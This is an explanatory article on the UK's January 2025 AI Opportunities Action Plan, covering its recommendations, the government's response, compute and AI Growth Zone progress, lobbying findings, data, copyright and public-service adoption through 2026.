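# The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025

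## What is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and who wrote it?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on how the British state should build up, use and profit from artificial intelligence. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for Keir Starmer's Labour government, which published and endorsed it on 13 January 2025. Clifford asked ministers to expand public computing power, speed up data centre construction, open public-sector data to researchers and companies, use AI in public services and take a stake in leading AI companies. The official text is *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the plan until July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and broke up the department.

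### From Bletchley Park to the commission

Before the plan, British AI policy was best known for its work on safety. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. His government also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, for dangerous abilities. The Conservatives had decided against a general AI law and left AI to each sector's regulators. In *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, Heywood (2025) recalls rumours late in their term that they would legislate on frontier models after all.

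Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024. On 26 July the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits* that Clifford would draw up a plan for AI and economic growth. Starmer later wrote that the commission came within days of the election. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists Clifford as starting as lead reviewer on 22 July, eighteen days after the election.

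The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024) focuses on growth, and none of the questions it lists concern the dangers of AI. Kyle's department asked how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, spread AI through the economy, use it in government, and improve the things adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation.

Clifford's recommendations were due in September 2024, and his formal term as reviewer ended on the 3rd of that month. The plan came out four months later. One footnote cites a government report consulted on 3 December, so somebody was still working on the text then.

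### Fifty recommendations in three parts

Clifford devoted recommendations 1 to 30, by far the largest share of the plan, to the foundations of AI (computing power, data, people and regulation). The best-known are a twentyfold expansion of the state's AI supercomputing capacity by 2030 and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres would get faster planning approval and power supply. He also wanted a scholarship scheme as prestigious as the Rhodes, starting with 100 students, and a government headhunting team to compete with AI companies for a handful of elite researchers. His target of tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 rests on internal DSIT estimates. He admitted that the existing figures were poor, as the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020, and recommendation 14 is to measure the skills gap.

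The regulatory proposals tend to favour speed. Clifford supported more money for AISI and asked the government to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. He suggested that if this failed to change regulators' behaviour, ministers should consider a central body with statutory power to license trials of AI products despite sector rules, and to take on the liability itself.

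Recommendations 31 to 49 concern adoption, mostly by the state. Clifford's method for public services is "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Scanning means tracking what AI can do and matching it to the government's problems, with an AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions" and regular contact with suppliers. In the pilot stage, a central team would quickly build prototypes or buy them through light procurement. Departments could get small sums for trials with little paperwork, and would face more checks only as the sums grew. Because bidding is expensive for small firms, Clifford also proposed paying start-ups for each round they passed in a competition. Successful pilots would then go to a scaling service with central money, so that a tool proven in one hospital or council could spread to others. His model for scaling was an NHS fund that had given £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering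 66 hospital trusts, for AI diagnostic tools.

Some of the plan's evidence for adopting AI is thin. Clifford wrote that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time, and that AI drafting cuts the time it takes to produce final documents in professional services by 20 to 80%. His footnote for both figures is "Business leader interviews, August 2024". He had better evidence that a marking tool reached 92% accuracy on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds, because that figure came from a Department for Education pilot with a published technical report.

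The third part, on "homegrown AI", contains only recommendation 50, the most radical in the plan. Clifford wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", by which he meant that it should have national champions among the companies at the frontier. Given the lead of the existing firms, he did not expect the market to produce one unaided, so he proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI. It could invest in companies, set up joint ventures, find sites for data centres, grant access to valuable public data and help founders move to Britain. In return, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. He cited as precedents Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which both steered industrial development directly. He did not discuss why their methods should work in an industry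 whose leaders are already established and mostly American.

### The asymmetric bet

Clifford justified all this as an "asymmetric bet". He wrote that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, though in his judgement experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue. If progress slows, he argued, Britain will still benefit from using today's systems and will keep the infrastructure and skilled people. If rapid progress continues, a country needs a stake in advanced AI to help shape science, technology and work, or those decisions will be made abroad. He concluded that in both cases the risks of investing too little look much greater than the risks of investing too much.

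This is close to what decision theorists call a dominance argument, in which one option is better however the uncertainty turns out. A full dominance argument would require knowing what the option costs, and Clifford gave no total cost for his 50 recommendations.

In a footnote, Clifford estimated that by 2030 each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computation. He used this, fairly, to show that a twentyfold expansion of public computing need not cost twenty times as much. But it is also a reason to wait. If AI progress slows, a government that held off buying chips in 2025 will have lost little and can buy the same capacity later for a fraction of the price. The argument for investing early is stronger for training people and putting public data in order, because skills and well-organised data go out of date much more slowly.

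If AI progress continues, the plan depends on a medium-sized state being able to get a meaningful stake in the technology. Clifford called the UK "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation". The government gave the plan £2 billion in the June 2025 spending review, of which up to £500 million was for the Sovereign AI unit, as The Stack reported. In the six months or so before the plan came out, private companies had announced more than £25 billion of investment in British data centres, about fifty times the unit's maximum funding. Clifford also expected the computing power used to train frontier models to keep growing until 2029 at roughly its recent pace, which had been ten-thousandfold in five years. If he was right, a public computing resource that grows twentyfold would shrink to about a five-hundredth of its former size relative to a frontier training run. Britain therefore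 cannot reach the frontier simply by spending money, but the supercomputers could still be useful for research, and Clifford never proposed that the state should train frontier models on them.

Clifford seems to have known this, which is why so much of recommendation 50 is about what a government can trade besides money. It can offer land with a grid connection, health and scientific data, visas, large contracts, and a working relationship with the intelligence services, none of which a company can get with money alone. I would call this the most plausible part of the case if Clifford had not told ministers, a few paragraphs earlier in the plan, to assume that most advanced economies would soon be doing much of what parts one and two recommend. A company that several governments are trying to attract does not have to give any of them much equity or influence.

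Having a stake in advanced AI is also different from being its "natural home", though Clifford mentioned the two together. He counted Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, among the country's strengths. It brings Britain jobs, tax and a great deal of expertise, but it belongs to an American company, and the British government has no seat on the board.

He left out or barely discussed some of the drawbacks. He recommended that the government deal with the environmental and security risks of data centres, but didn't estimate how much electricity they would use. He accepted that AI would replace some jobs, but didn't estimate how many. Most importantly, when he weighed doing too much against doing too little, he treated the risk of doing too much as essentially wasted effort and money. He didn't include the possibility that faster AI development might itself do harm, although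 he hoped that a stake in AI would give Britain some say over safety.

By late 2026, AI progress had clearly continued, as Clifford had forecast. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that frontier AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected and that this brought huge risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Events have also made the missing cost much harder to ignore.

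### Where the £400 billion comes from

The plan's most striking claim is that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. Clifford took this figure from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a study by the consultancy Public First, which he cites in a footnote. He does not explain how Public First reached the figure, and a study of what one technology company contributes to the country is an odd basis for a national strategy. The figure also covers AI adoption in general, not just what the 50 recommendations would add, and businesses would have adopted a good deal of AI without them.

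The figure is also large. If it means extra output per year by 2030, it equals roughly a seventh of the UK economy, which is somewhat under £3 trillion. When Kyle announced the commission, the government quoted a more cautious estimate from the International Monetary Fund, which put productivity gains at up to 1.5% a year and said they might arrive only gradually. Five years at that top rate compounds to less than 8%.

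### What the government accepted

Reports on the plan often say that the government accepted all 50 recommendations. Starmer did endorse the plan and promise to take the recommendations forward. The details are in a separate document, the government response, published as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), where each recommendation has its own reply. Ministers wrote "Agree" beside 47 of them, a count that the law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* also gives. The other three were:

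- **Recommendation 13**, a set of British media cleared of copyright problems and licensed for training AI. Ministers partially agreed, and promised to talk to industry about what role the government might play.
- **Recommendation 21**, on using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. Clifford had pointed out that the Indian Institutes of Technology were missing from the list for the High Potential Individual visa. Ministers partially agreed, and replied that such graduates could apply through other routes.
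- **Recommendation 24**, reform of the copyright rules on text and data mining, the copying of works for computer analysis. Here ministers neither agreed nor disagreed. They had already launched a consultation.

When ministers answered "Agree" to a recommendation, what they committed to varied considerably. For Growth Zones, they named a first site, at Culham in Oxfordshire, though it depended on finding a private partner. For recommendations 7 to 12, on public data, they said only that DSIT would "explore" how to take them forward. They also agreed that government should procure smartly from the AI ecosystem, but their reply just repeated that DSIT would do this, without saying how.

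In several places ministers agreed to something weaker than Clifford had asked for. He wanted a long-term plan for computing backed by a ten-year investment commitment, but they offered a ten-year roadmap. He wanted to require all regulators to report on AI innovation, but they said departments would request this from regulators with significant AI activities. He proposed paying AI specialists in government at least 75% of the private-sector rate, but the reply about hiring them does not mention pay. Ministers also left most of the funding to the spending review later in the year. The 47 agreements are therefore better evidence that the government liked the plan's direction than of what it had committed to do.

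### Clifford in government

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people before they have a company, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. He served both Conservative and Labour prime ministers. From August to November 2023 he was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. The Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* credits him with helping to create AISI. He joined the institute's advisory board the day after the summit ended.

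On the day the plan came out, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) describes the job as helping to carry out the plan, advising on attracting talent and on sovereign AI, and representing the government to leading AI companies. The role was unpaid, and Clifford kept his outside business interests under conditions agreed with DSIT. He reported directly to Starmer and Kyle.

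The appointment was for a year, but in June 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of July to spend more time with a sick family member. Press accounts of how long he had served do not match. Nugent (2025), in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*, gives six months, while Hersey (2025), in *UK prime minister's national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*, quotes Clifford's own description of a year-long "tour of duty". Both are right. Clifford was adviser from January to July 2025, a little over six months, and he was counting from the commission in July 2024. (On paper he held neither the reviewer's nor the adviser's post between early September and mid-January.)

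Clifford's departure came about a week after the spending review funded the plan, with no successor in sight. Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told The Stack that it showed "just how fragile the current architecture is". Starmer soon filled the post, appointing Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, on 15 August. She would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025) gives her a somewhat different brief from Clifford's, which covers preparing for the effects of "transformative AI" as well as unlocking its benefits. UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025) quotes Clifford calling her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

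### The change of government in July 2026

Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July, Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported his first appointments and the end of the separate science department. Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister at DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI all moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, describes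 DSIT's whole remit as folded into BIST, except for online safety and digital duties, and so misses the AI brief's move to the Cabinet Office.

As a result, no single department is in charge of the plan any more. Clifford had relied on DSIT to do the scanning, build the prototypes and scale up what worked. Now the Cabinet Office is responsible for public-sector adoption, while the government's own AI developers sit in the digital service, under another department. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the break-up a mistake for similar reasons, and notes that Narayan's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which has the digital service. She also points out that the service struggled to push through digital change when it was previously based in the Cabinet Office.

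Burnham's answer to the coordination problem is an AI Taskforce beside Downing Street, led by Narayan and chaired by Patrick Vallance, the former science minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce is to direct and carry out the government's whole AI strategy. Leung stepped back from Clifford's old post as adviser at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, leaving it vacant again, but stayed on part-time as AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office promised a replacement "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

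## Has the promised computing capacity been built?

Only a small part of the promised computing capacity has been built. By the government's latest count, the state has a twentieth of the public computing capacity it wants by 2030. Private developers have begun work on only a fraction of the data centres they have announced.

Clifford divided the computing power, or compute, that Britain needs into three types according to who controls it. The public sector owns or allocates sovereign compute. Private companies own domestic compute, which is located in Britain. International compute is capacity abroad that British researchers can use under agreements with allies, for example through EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. The published plan gives no formula for the proportions, but Clifford wrote that sovereign compute would almost certainly be the smallest part. He wanted enough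 of it to support research on national priorities, let academics and start-ups train models, and keep critical services running if the market for compute broke down. For most of the rest, the plan depends on companies choosing to build in Britain.

### The public supercomputers

Clifford's twentyfold target applies to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for AI. DSIT counts 2 exaFLOPs (2 billion billion arithmetic operations per second) of AI compute in 2024 and 21 in 2025, and aims for 420 in 2030. To its credit, the government measures the twentyfold increase from the 2025 figure rather than from what was running when Clifford wrote, since twenty times the 2024 figure would have been only 40 exaFLOPs.

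Nearly all of the rise in computing capacity in 2025 must have come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened that July. Sunak's government had ordered it in 2023, but ministers present it as progress on the plan.

Clifford's footnotes allow a rough estimate of the target's cost. He assumed that a pound would buy eight times as much computing capacity by 2030, so the chips for twenty times the capacity would cost 20/8, or 2.5 times, as much as the original chips. He also assumed that the same computation would need a quarter of the power, so the larger system would use 20/4, or five times, as much electricity. The 2.5 figure is a best case because it assumes the government buys everything at 2030 prices. Halfway through the period, a pound would buy only about 2.8 times as much as at the start, and the same capacity would cost about seven times the original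 sum.

In another footnote, Clifford assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold a year. Over five years they would grow about 1,000 times, against 20 times for the AIRR. Relative to those requirements, an AIRR that hit its target would be about a fiftieth of its former size. It would fall even further behind frontier training runs, which he expected to grow faster still. Clifford wrote that Britain must "run to stand still", but on his own assumption standing still would take more than 21,000 exaFLOPs, not 420. A twentyfold expansion might well be enough for the more modest aims he set out, which were for the AIRR to be able to train several AI models a year and stay up to date for research.

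DSIT reported in January 2026 that the government had committed £2 billion to the expansion and earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity. The government also planned to increase supercomputing capacity at Cambridge, home of the Dawn machine, sixfold by spring 2026, and was putting £750 million into the next national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI was the only new machine running at that point. The Edinburgh machine is at least partly for general scientific computing, which Clifford left out of his review, though he urged ministers to decide on it quickly.

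The Cambridge expansion adds little to the total. Even if all 2 exaFLOPs of the 2024 capacity were in Cambridge, a sixfold increase would add about 10 and bring the country to 31, or 7% of the target. The other 93% would have to come from Edinburgh, the cloud and anything else the £2 billion buys.

### How an AI Growth Zone works

The government's main tool for domestic compute is the AI Growth Zone, a place that can support more than 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the capacity of all British data centres at about 2 gigawatts (GW), so a single zone could add a quarter to the national total.

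DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), which set out what a zone gets, called grid connections the biggest obstacle and promised two new ways around the queue. A zone can get priority for capacity freed when another project drops out, and the government can have capacity held at a particular connection point until a zone is ready to use it. Officials were also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company. DSIT expected its reforms together to cut the wait for power by up to five years.

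Data centres in some zones will also get cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the lines can carry south, and dealing with the surplus costs money. Data centres nearby can use that power, and the government wants to pass the saving on to them. From April 2027 the discount is to be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT estimated that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. The two Welsh zones and the Oxfordshire zone will not get the discount.

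DSIT promised a £4.5 million team of specialists to help councils with planning applications. In England, ministers can also protect land for a zone's later expansion and take over a decision from a council. Clark and colleagues explain that ministers have since required English councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and allowed developers to opt for a decision by the secretary of state instead of the council.

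Each AI Growth Zone gets up to £5 million for local skills, start-ups and AI adoption. Councils in England will keep all the growth in business rates for 25 years, which DSIT estimated at £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site. A delivery unit, due to open in January 2026, was to give every zone an account manager and a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials. The electricity discounts and the new business-rates rules do not start until April 2027, so it is too early to judge the zones on the full package.

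### What stands in the five zones

By January 2026 the government had designated five zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. DSIT said it would add a few more, but Clark and colleagues still counted five on 23 November.

Construction is most visible in Lanarkshire. According to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), the developer DataVita has raised £300 million from a group of banks, with a £202 million guarantee from the state-owned National Wealth Fund. DataVita will expand its existing data centre and build a second. Its managing director says the work is well advanced and customers have contracted for every megawatt. The Scottish government puts total private investment in the zone at more than £8 billion, so the £300 million is less than 4% of the total.

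Developers in the North East already had planning permission for ten large data centres in March 2025, six months before ministers announced the AI Growth Zone there, and nobody had plans for any more. Much of what is known about the zone's origins comes from *Zoned Out*, a report that the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption published on 27 October 2026. EuropeanPowell, a campaigning blogger who advised on the report and so is not a neutral source, sets out its findings in detail in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026). Clark and colleagues still use the future tense for the £10 billion campus at Blyth, which could hold up to ten data centres.

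In South Wales, developers have planning permission for another campus of ten data centres on the site of the old Ford engine plant at Bridgend, according to *The Data Centre Land Grab* (Powell, 2026), which the same blogger wrote under his own name. For North Wales, DSIT points to small modular reactors as a nearby source of power, but these have not yet been built.

Culham in Oxfordshire was the first zone, so it should be the furthest ahead. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports an analysis by the property data firm Search Acumen, which found that South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024. This is weak evidence by itself, since a single permission can cover a very large campus, but it gives no sign that the designation has sped anything up.

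### The investment and jobs figures

In January 2026 DSIT described AI Growth Zones as "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* more accurately calls the investment prospective.

When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it was set to attract up to £20 billion. Spotlight on Corruption asked DSIT under freedom of information law where this figure came from. DSIT answered that it was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. No company had promised to spend the £20 billion.

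The job figures are no better. The government promised 5,000 jobs in the North East. DSIT later acknowledged to the campaign group Foxglove that its estimates for the region came from the data centres' developer, and that it had reused the figure for South Wales. It scaled the North East figure down to 3,400 for Lanarkshire, a number the Cabinet Office was still using in August 2026. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, from the consultancy Oxford Economics. If DSIT also counted the full 5,000 for South Wales, about 13,400 of its roughly 15,000 jobs come from one developer's estimate for one region.

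Most of the jobs are also temporary or indirect. A minister said that the North East project would directly create 1,600 jobs, 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs across ten data centres, the same number that Clark and colleagues give for Blyth. At £10 billion for the campus, that is £25 million of investment per permanent job. Clifford had recommended the zones partly for "local rejuvenation", but data centres are poor value as a jobs programme for former industrial towns. They can still be worth having for their computing capacity.

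### Who ministers met

*Zoned Out*, by Kamila Kingstone and Susan Hawley, mainly examines who met ministers and the most senior officials about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. It draws on freedom of information requests. By their count, 79.3% of the organisations in ministerial meetings were businesses. Spotlight on Corruption gets 84% by counting meetings instead of organisations and including trade associations. Ministers met 137 businesses, many of them more than once, and two community groups. Ministers met both groups only after the government had decided to designate their area. One of the groups, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, met the science secretary, Liz Kendall, on the day she announced the zone.

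Neither ministers nor the two top grades of civil servant met any environmental organisations. Ministers met research institutes and the Trades Union Congress on 9 January 2025, two working days before the plan came out. In the three months before *Delivering AI Growth Zones* was published, all 30 outside parties that ministers met on AI infrastructure were businesses. Five of the ten councils and devolved governments affected by the zones had no contact with DSIT's ministers or top officials before designation, apart from their formal applications.

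A high share of business meetings is unsurprising, since companies build the data centres and ministers have to negotiate with them. The count leaves out junior officials, who may have spoken to more people, but it also leaves out meetings that Clifford held as an unpaid adviser, because the government does not publish them. The most damaging finding is that there were no meetings with environmental groups, even though the policy's main side effects are on electricity and water. Kingstone and Hawley also found that a government working group on the sustainability of data centres had no environmental group among its members and had met only once by July 2026.

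They counted 38 ministers, advisers and senior civil servants who had left for AI companies by September 2026. One was Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI opportunities, who became chief strategy officer of the data centre company Nscale UK in June 2025. Spotlight on Corruption wants new data centres paused until stricter rules are in place, and environmental and social assessments for each zone published immediately.

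*Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, includes the government's reply. A spokesperson said that ministers meet companies to make sure data centres benefit the places that host them, that local planning deals with community benefits in most cases, and that the government would "welcome opportunities" to hear from environmental groups. The reported reply does not dispute the nonprofit's figures. The government has also said repeatedly that it engaged with environmental organisations on data centres, but *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) found no evidence of this.

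### Waiting for the grid

In its plans for the zones, DSIT called the grid connection system "vastly oversubscribed", and Clark and colleagues report that developers can wait years for permission to connect. Some requests are speculative and hold up the serious projects behind them, so DSIT wants to remove the speculative requests and give the zones priority.

Nscale planned a major AI data centre with Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, but delays in securing power threatened the timetable and Microsoft withdrew (Koopman, 2026, *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*). Loughton is not in any of the five zones, so this is not evidence against them and, if anything, supports Clifford's case for having them.

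The government's latest response, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), came with the Budget of 28 October 2026. It estimates that Britain needs 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times its current data centre capacity for all purposes. The covenant sets five voluntary tests, on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. "Strategic" data centres that pass them will get help with a faster grid connection. A few "exceptionally strategic" ones will be able to generate their own power on site while they wait, for example with gas turbines. Gas turbines would not meet Clifford's request that the zones speed up the supply of clean power.

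Faster connections may not be enough. Koopman cites an analysis that the group Science Works published the day after the Budget. It found that only 13% of planned British data centre capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that "demand for UK compute might be low too". Worldwide demand for AI compute is not low, so the problem is more likely the cost of running it in Britain. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank that Clark and colleagues cite, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Closing that gap would take a cut of three-quarters, and the zones' discount of at most £24 per megawatt-hour is far smaller than that.

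### Electricity, water and local opposition

Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and Clark and colleagues report that their consumption is likely to quadruple by 2030, to around a tenth of the country's present use. Some also need a lot of water for cooling, depending on their size and design. Clifford set no limits on their use of electricity or water.

Under the covenant, new data centres should use no more than 1.3 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, recirculate their cooling water, and supply waste heat to nearby buildings that can use it. Strategic data centres should also publish their energy and water use every year. *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, as saying that the covenant would "throw our climate commitments under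 the bus". She has a point about enforcement, because a developer that doesn't want government help can ignore the tests and still apply for planning permission under the ordinary rules. Developers have proposed at least 6 GW of data centres in Scotland alone, as much as the government wants for the whole UK.

*Britain’s Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes mounting opposition from people who live near data centre projects. Fourteen local campaigns rallied at the Scottish Parliament in September 2026, and residents are fighting projects from a village in Fife to Brick Lane in east London. Bot Mutiny reports that a taskforce including Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco has told ministers that they have about twelve months to head off the opposition, and has asked them to let councils keep more of the tax revenue.

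## What came of the proposals on data, public services and British AI companies?

The government has set up most of the programmes and bodies that Clifford proposed in these areas, but few have measured results. A year after the plan, ministers had still not settled the copyright question. In January 2026 the government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. That seems to be the latest count, and the department that published it no longer exists.

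### What "met" means

In her foreword to the progress report, Liz Kendall wrote that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. The introduction has a more careful version, that it had "met our commitments against" 38 of them. The difference matters because DSIT had only promised to explore the data recommendations, so it could meet that commitment just by exploring them.

The government also assessed its own progress. The data science team at Number 10 built the public dashboard that tracks the 50 actions, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The trade body techUK welcomed the results, but noted in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that the most notable progress was in planning compute, designating AI Growth Zones, starting skills programmes and founding new institutions. Much of the work closest to real-world effects was still under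 way, including scaling pilots nationally and helping small firms adopt AI.

The Sovereign AI unit is a good example of progress that consisted of launching something. Clifford asked the government to create the unit, and it had done so by January 2026, but the unit had not yet bought a share in any company. By contrast, DSIT could cite the number of scans on which AI diagnostic tools had been used to support its claim that it had met the target for spreading them.

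Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, is much harsher in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (2026). He argues that dashboards record money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, but not whether Britain's growth has changed. One year is too short for growth figures to show that, so this is a hard test. More usefully, he argues that unclear liability and fragmented data, more than a shortage of skills, hold British firms back from AI by making large projects risky. If he is right, the million AI courses that DSIT counts among its achievements won't do much for adoption. He offers no data for this argument, though techUK cites government research that found adoption cautious, uneven and mostly limited to off-the-shelf tools.

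### The National Data Library

Clifford thought data that current AI models had not been trained on was particularly valuable, and that the state held a lot of it. The National Data Library is the government's programme for making such data available. He wanted the library to pick at least five high-impact public datasets quickly (recommendation 7), shape what public bodies collect in future and invite outsiders to propose datasets (8), and publish guidance on releasing data in a form AI developers can use (9). He also recommended offering researchers and start-ups proprietary data with compute (10), paying for new datasets (11), and rewarding universities and companies that open up their own (12).

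The library received over £100 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had published the guidance and opened its first call for proposals, partly to find out what data people want. DSIT also planned to link Isambard-AI and the future Edinburgh supercomputer to large data facilities, much as Clifford had suggested in recommendation 10.

The Health Data Research Service has far more funding than the National Data Library. The government and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, have committed up to £600 million to give researchers a single secure point of access to regional and national health datasets. Its first chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, took the job in January 2026.

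It is hard to find five datasets that researchers can use as a result of the plan. DSIT named two projects under high-impact public data that it had begun to open up. One was the health data service, which had only just found someone to run it. The other was a store of curriculum and assessment material meant to make AI tools more accurate for teachers. DSIT described it as in development. Clifford had asked the government only to identify five datasets it would "seek to make available", so it could meet that action before researchers received any data.

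Health records are probably the most valuable data the state has, and they are also among the most sensitive. Clifford recommended weighing privacy and public trust when choosing datasets, and exploring synthetic data, which is artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Synthetic data only partly solves the problem, because the more faithfully it reproduces the rare cases that interest medical researchers, the more it can reveal about actual patients. DSIT prefers to keep the real data in a secure environment and bring the researchers and their models to it. That is safer, but someone still has to check what a trained model has memorised before it leaves the environment.

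Clifford also called government datasets a public asset and said ministers should think carefully about their value, but he suggested no way of pricing them. Pricing is harder because he wanted the Sovereign AI unit to offer companies the most valuable datasets as part of a deal (recommendation 50), and the state can't bargain with data it has already published. Ministers will have to choose, for each dataset, between publishing it and trading access for a stake.

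Work on information that is already public is easier. The Open Data Institute's *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver?* reports that chatbots often give wrong answers about British public services, even though they scrape government sources, because departments often don't publish in formats that AI systems can use well. Fixing this would raise almost no privacy objections.

### Copyright and the Creative Content Exchange

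Developers train AI models on huge numbers of copied works. British law allows this kind of copying, known as text and data mining, without permission for non-commercial research, but a company training a commercial model generally needs a licence. The EU also allows commercial mining unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. In recommendation 24, Clifford asked for rules "at least as competitive as the EU" and argued that the European approach supports innovation while leaving rights holders in control.

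The creative industries have fought proposals to loosen copyright rules. Under an opt-out, developers would not have to ask permission; writers and musicians would instead have to reserve the rights to every copy of their work online, often without knowing who is taking it. But a strict British rule protects creators less than it appears to, because copyright is national and a developer can train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain. Britain could lose AI training to other countries without its artists earning any licence fees.

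Clifford wrote that the uncertainty had "gone on too long". A year later, City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved and that ministers insisted they had taken no final decisions. Until Parliament changes the law, companies need permission to mine British works commercially in Britain.

Recommendation 13, which called for a copyright-cleared dataset of British media, got further even though ministers had only partially agreed to it. They announced the Creative Content Exchange in June 2025, and by January 2026 it was being piloted with twelve cultural institutions, including the National Archives, the Natural History Museum and the Royal Armouries. The exchange is a marketplace where these institutions can license their digitised collections, whereas Clifford had imagined a single training dataset to license around the world.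 Its prospects depend partly on recommendation 24, because developers will pay less for licences if the law lets them copy similar material for free.

### AI in public services

AI tools now assist with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, through the AI Diagnostic Fund. The £21 million fund predates the plan, so little of this result is due to the plan.

The figure of 2.4 million scans also measures use. DSIT wrote that the tools speed up diagnosis and improve care, but it gave no figures for cancers found earlier, false alarms or waiting times with and without AI. Any of these could have improved or worsened. If a radiologist checks every AI reading as carefully as before, the tool may catch things that people miss, but it won't save any time. Kendall said AI had halved treatment time for stroke patients, but she cited no study or comparison.

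Results in local government are smaller. Minute, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 councils by January 2026, an average of about 45 in each. DSIT expected to offer Extract, which turns planning documents into usable data, to every council by spring 2026. The department had only put out a tender for another planning tool, which would help officials decide applications. It hoped this tool would halve the time taken to decide the simplest applications, with regional trials by May 2026 and a national roll-out from 2027.

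In her foreword, Kendall says the government had "launched" trials of AI tutoring in schools, but later in the document DSIT says it had announced them and would start the tenders by March. The document's figure of 450,000 poorer pupils is the number who might eventually get a tutor.

To get tools beyond the pilot stage, DSIT designed tenders that should bring products to regional scale in six months, and gave companies a single point of contact at the government's Incubator for AI. Burnham's ministers have since added more money. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced a contest for start-ups with almost five times the funding of the NHS diagnostic fund.

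### The Sovereign AI unit's offer

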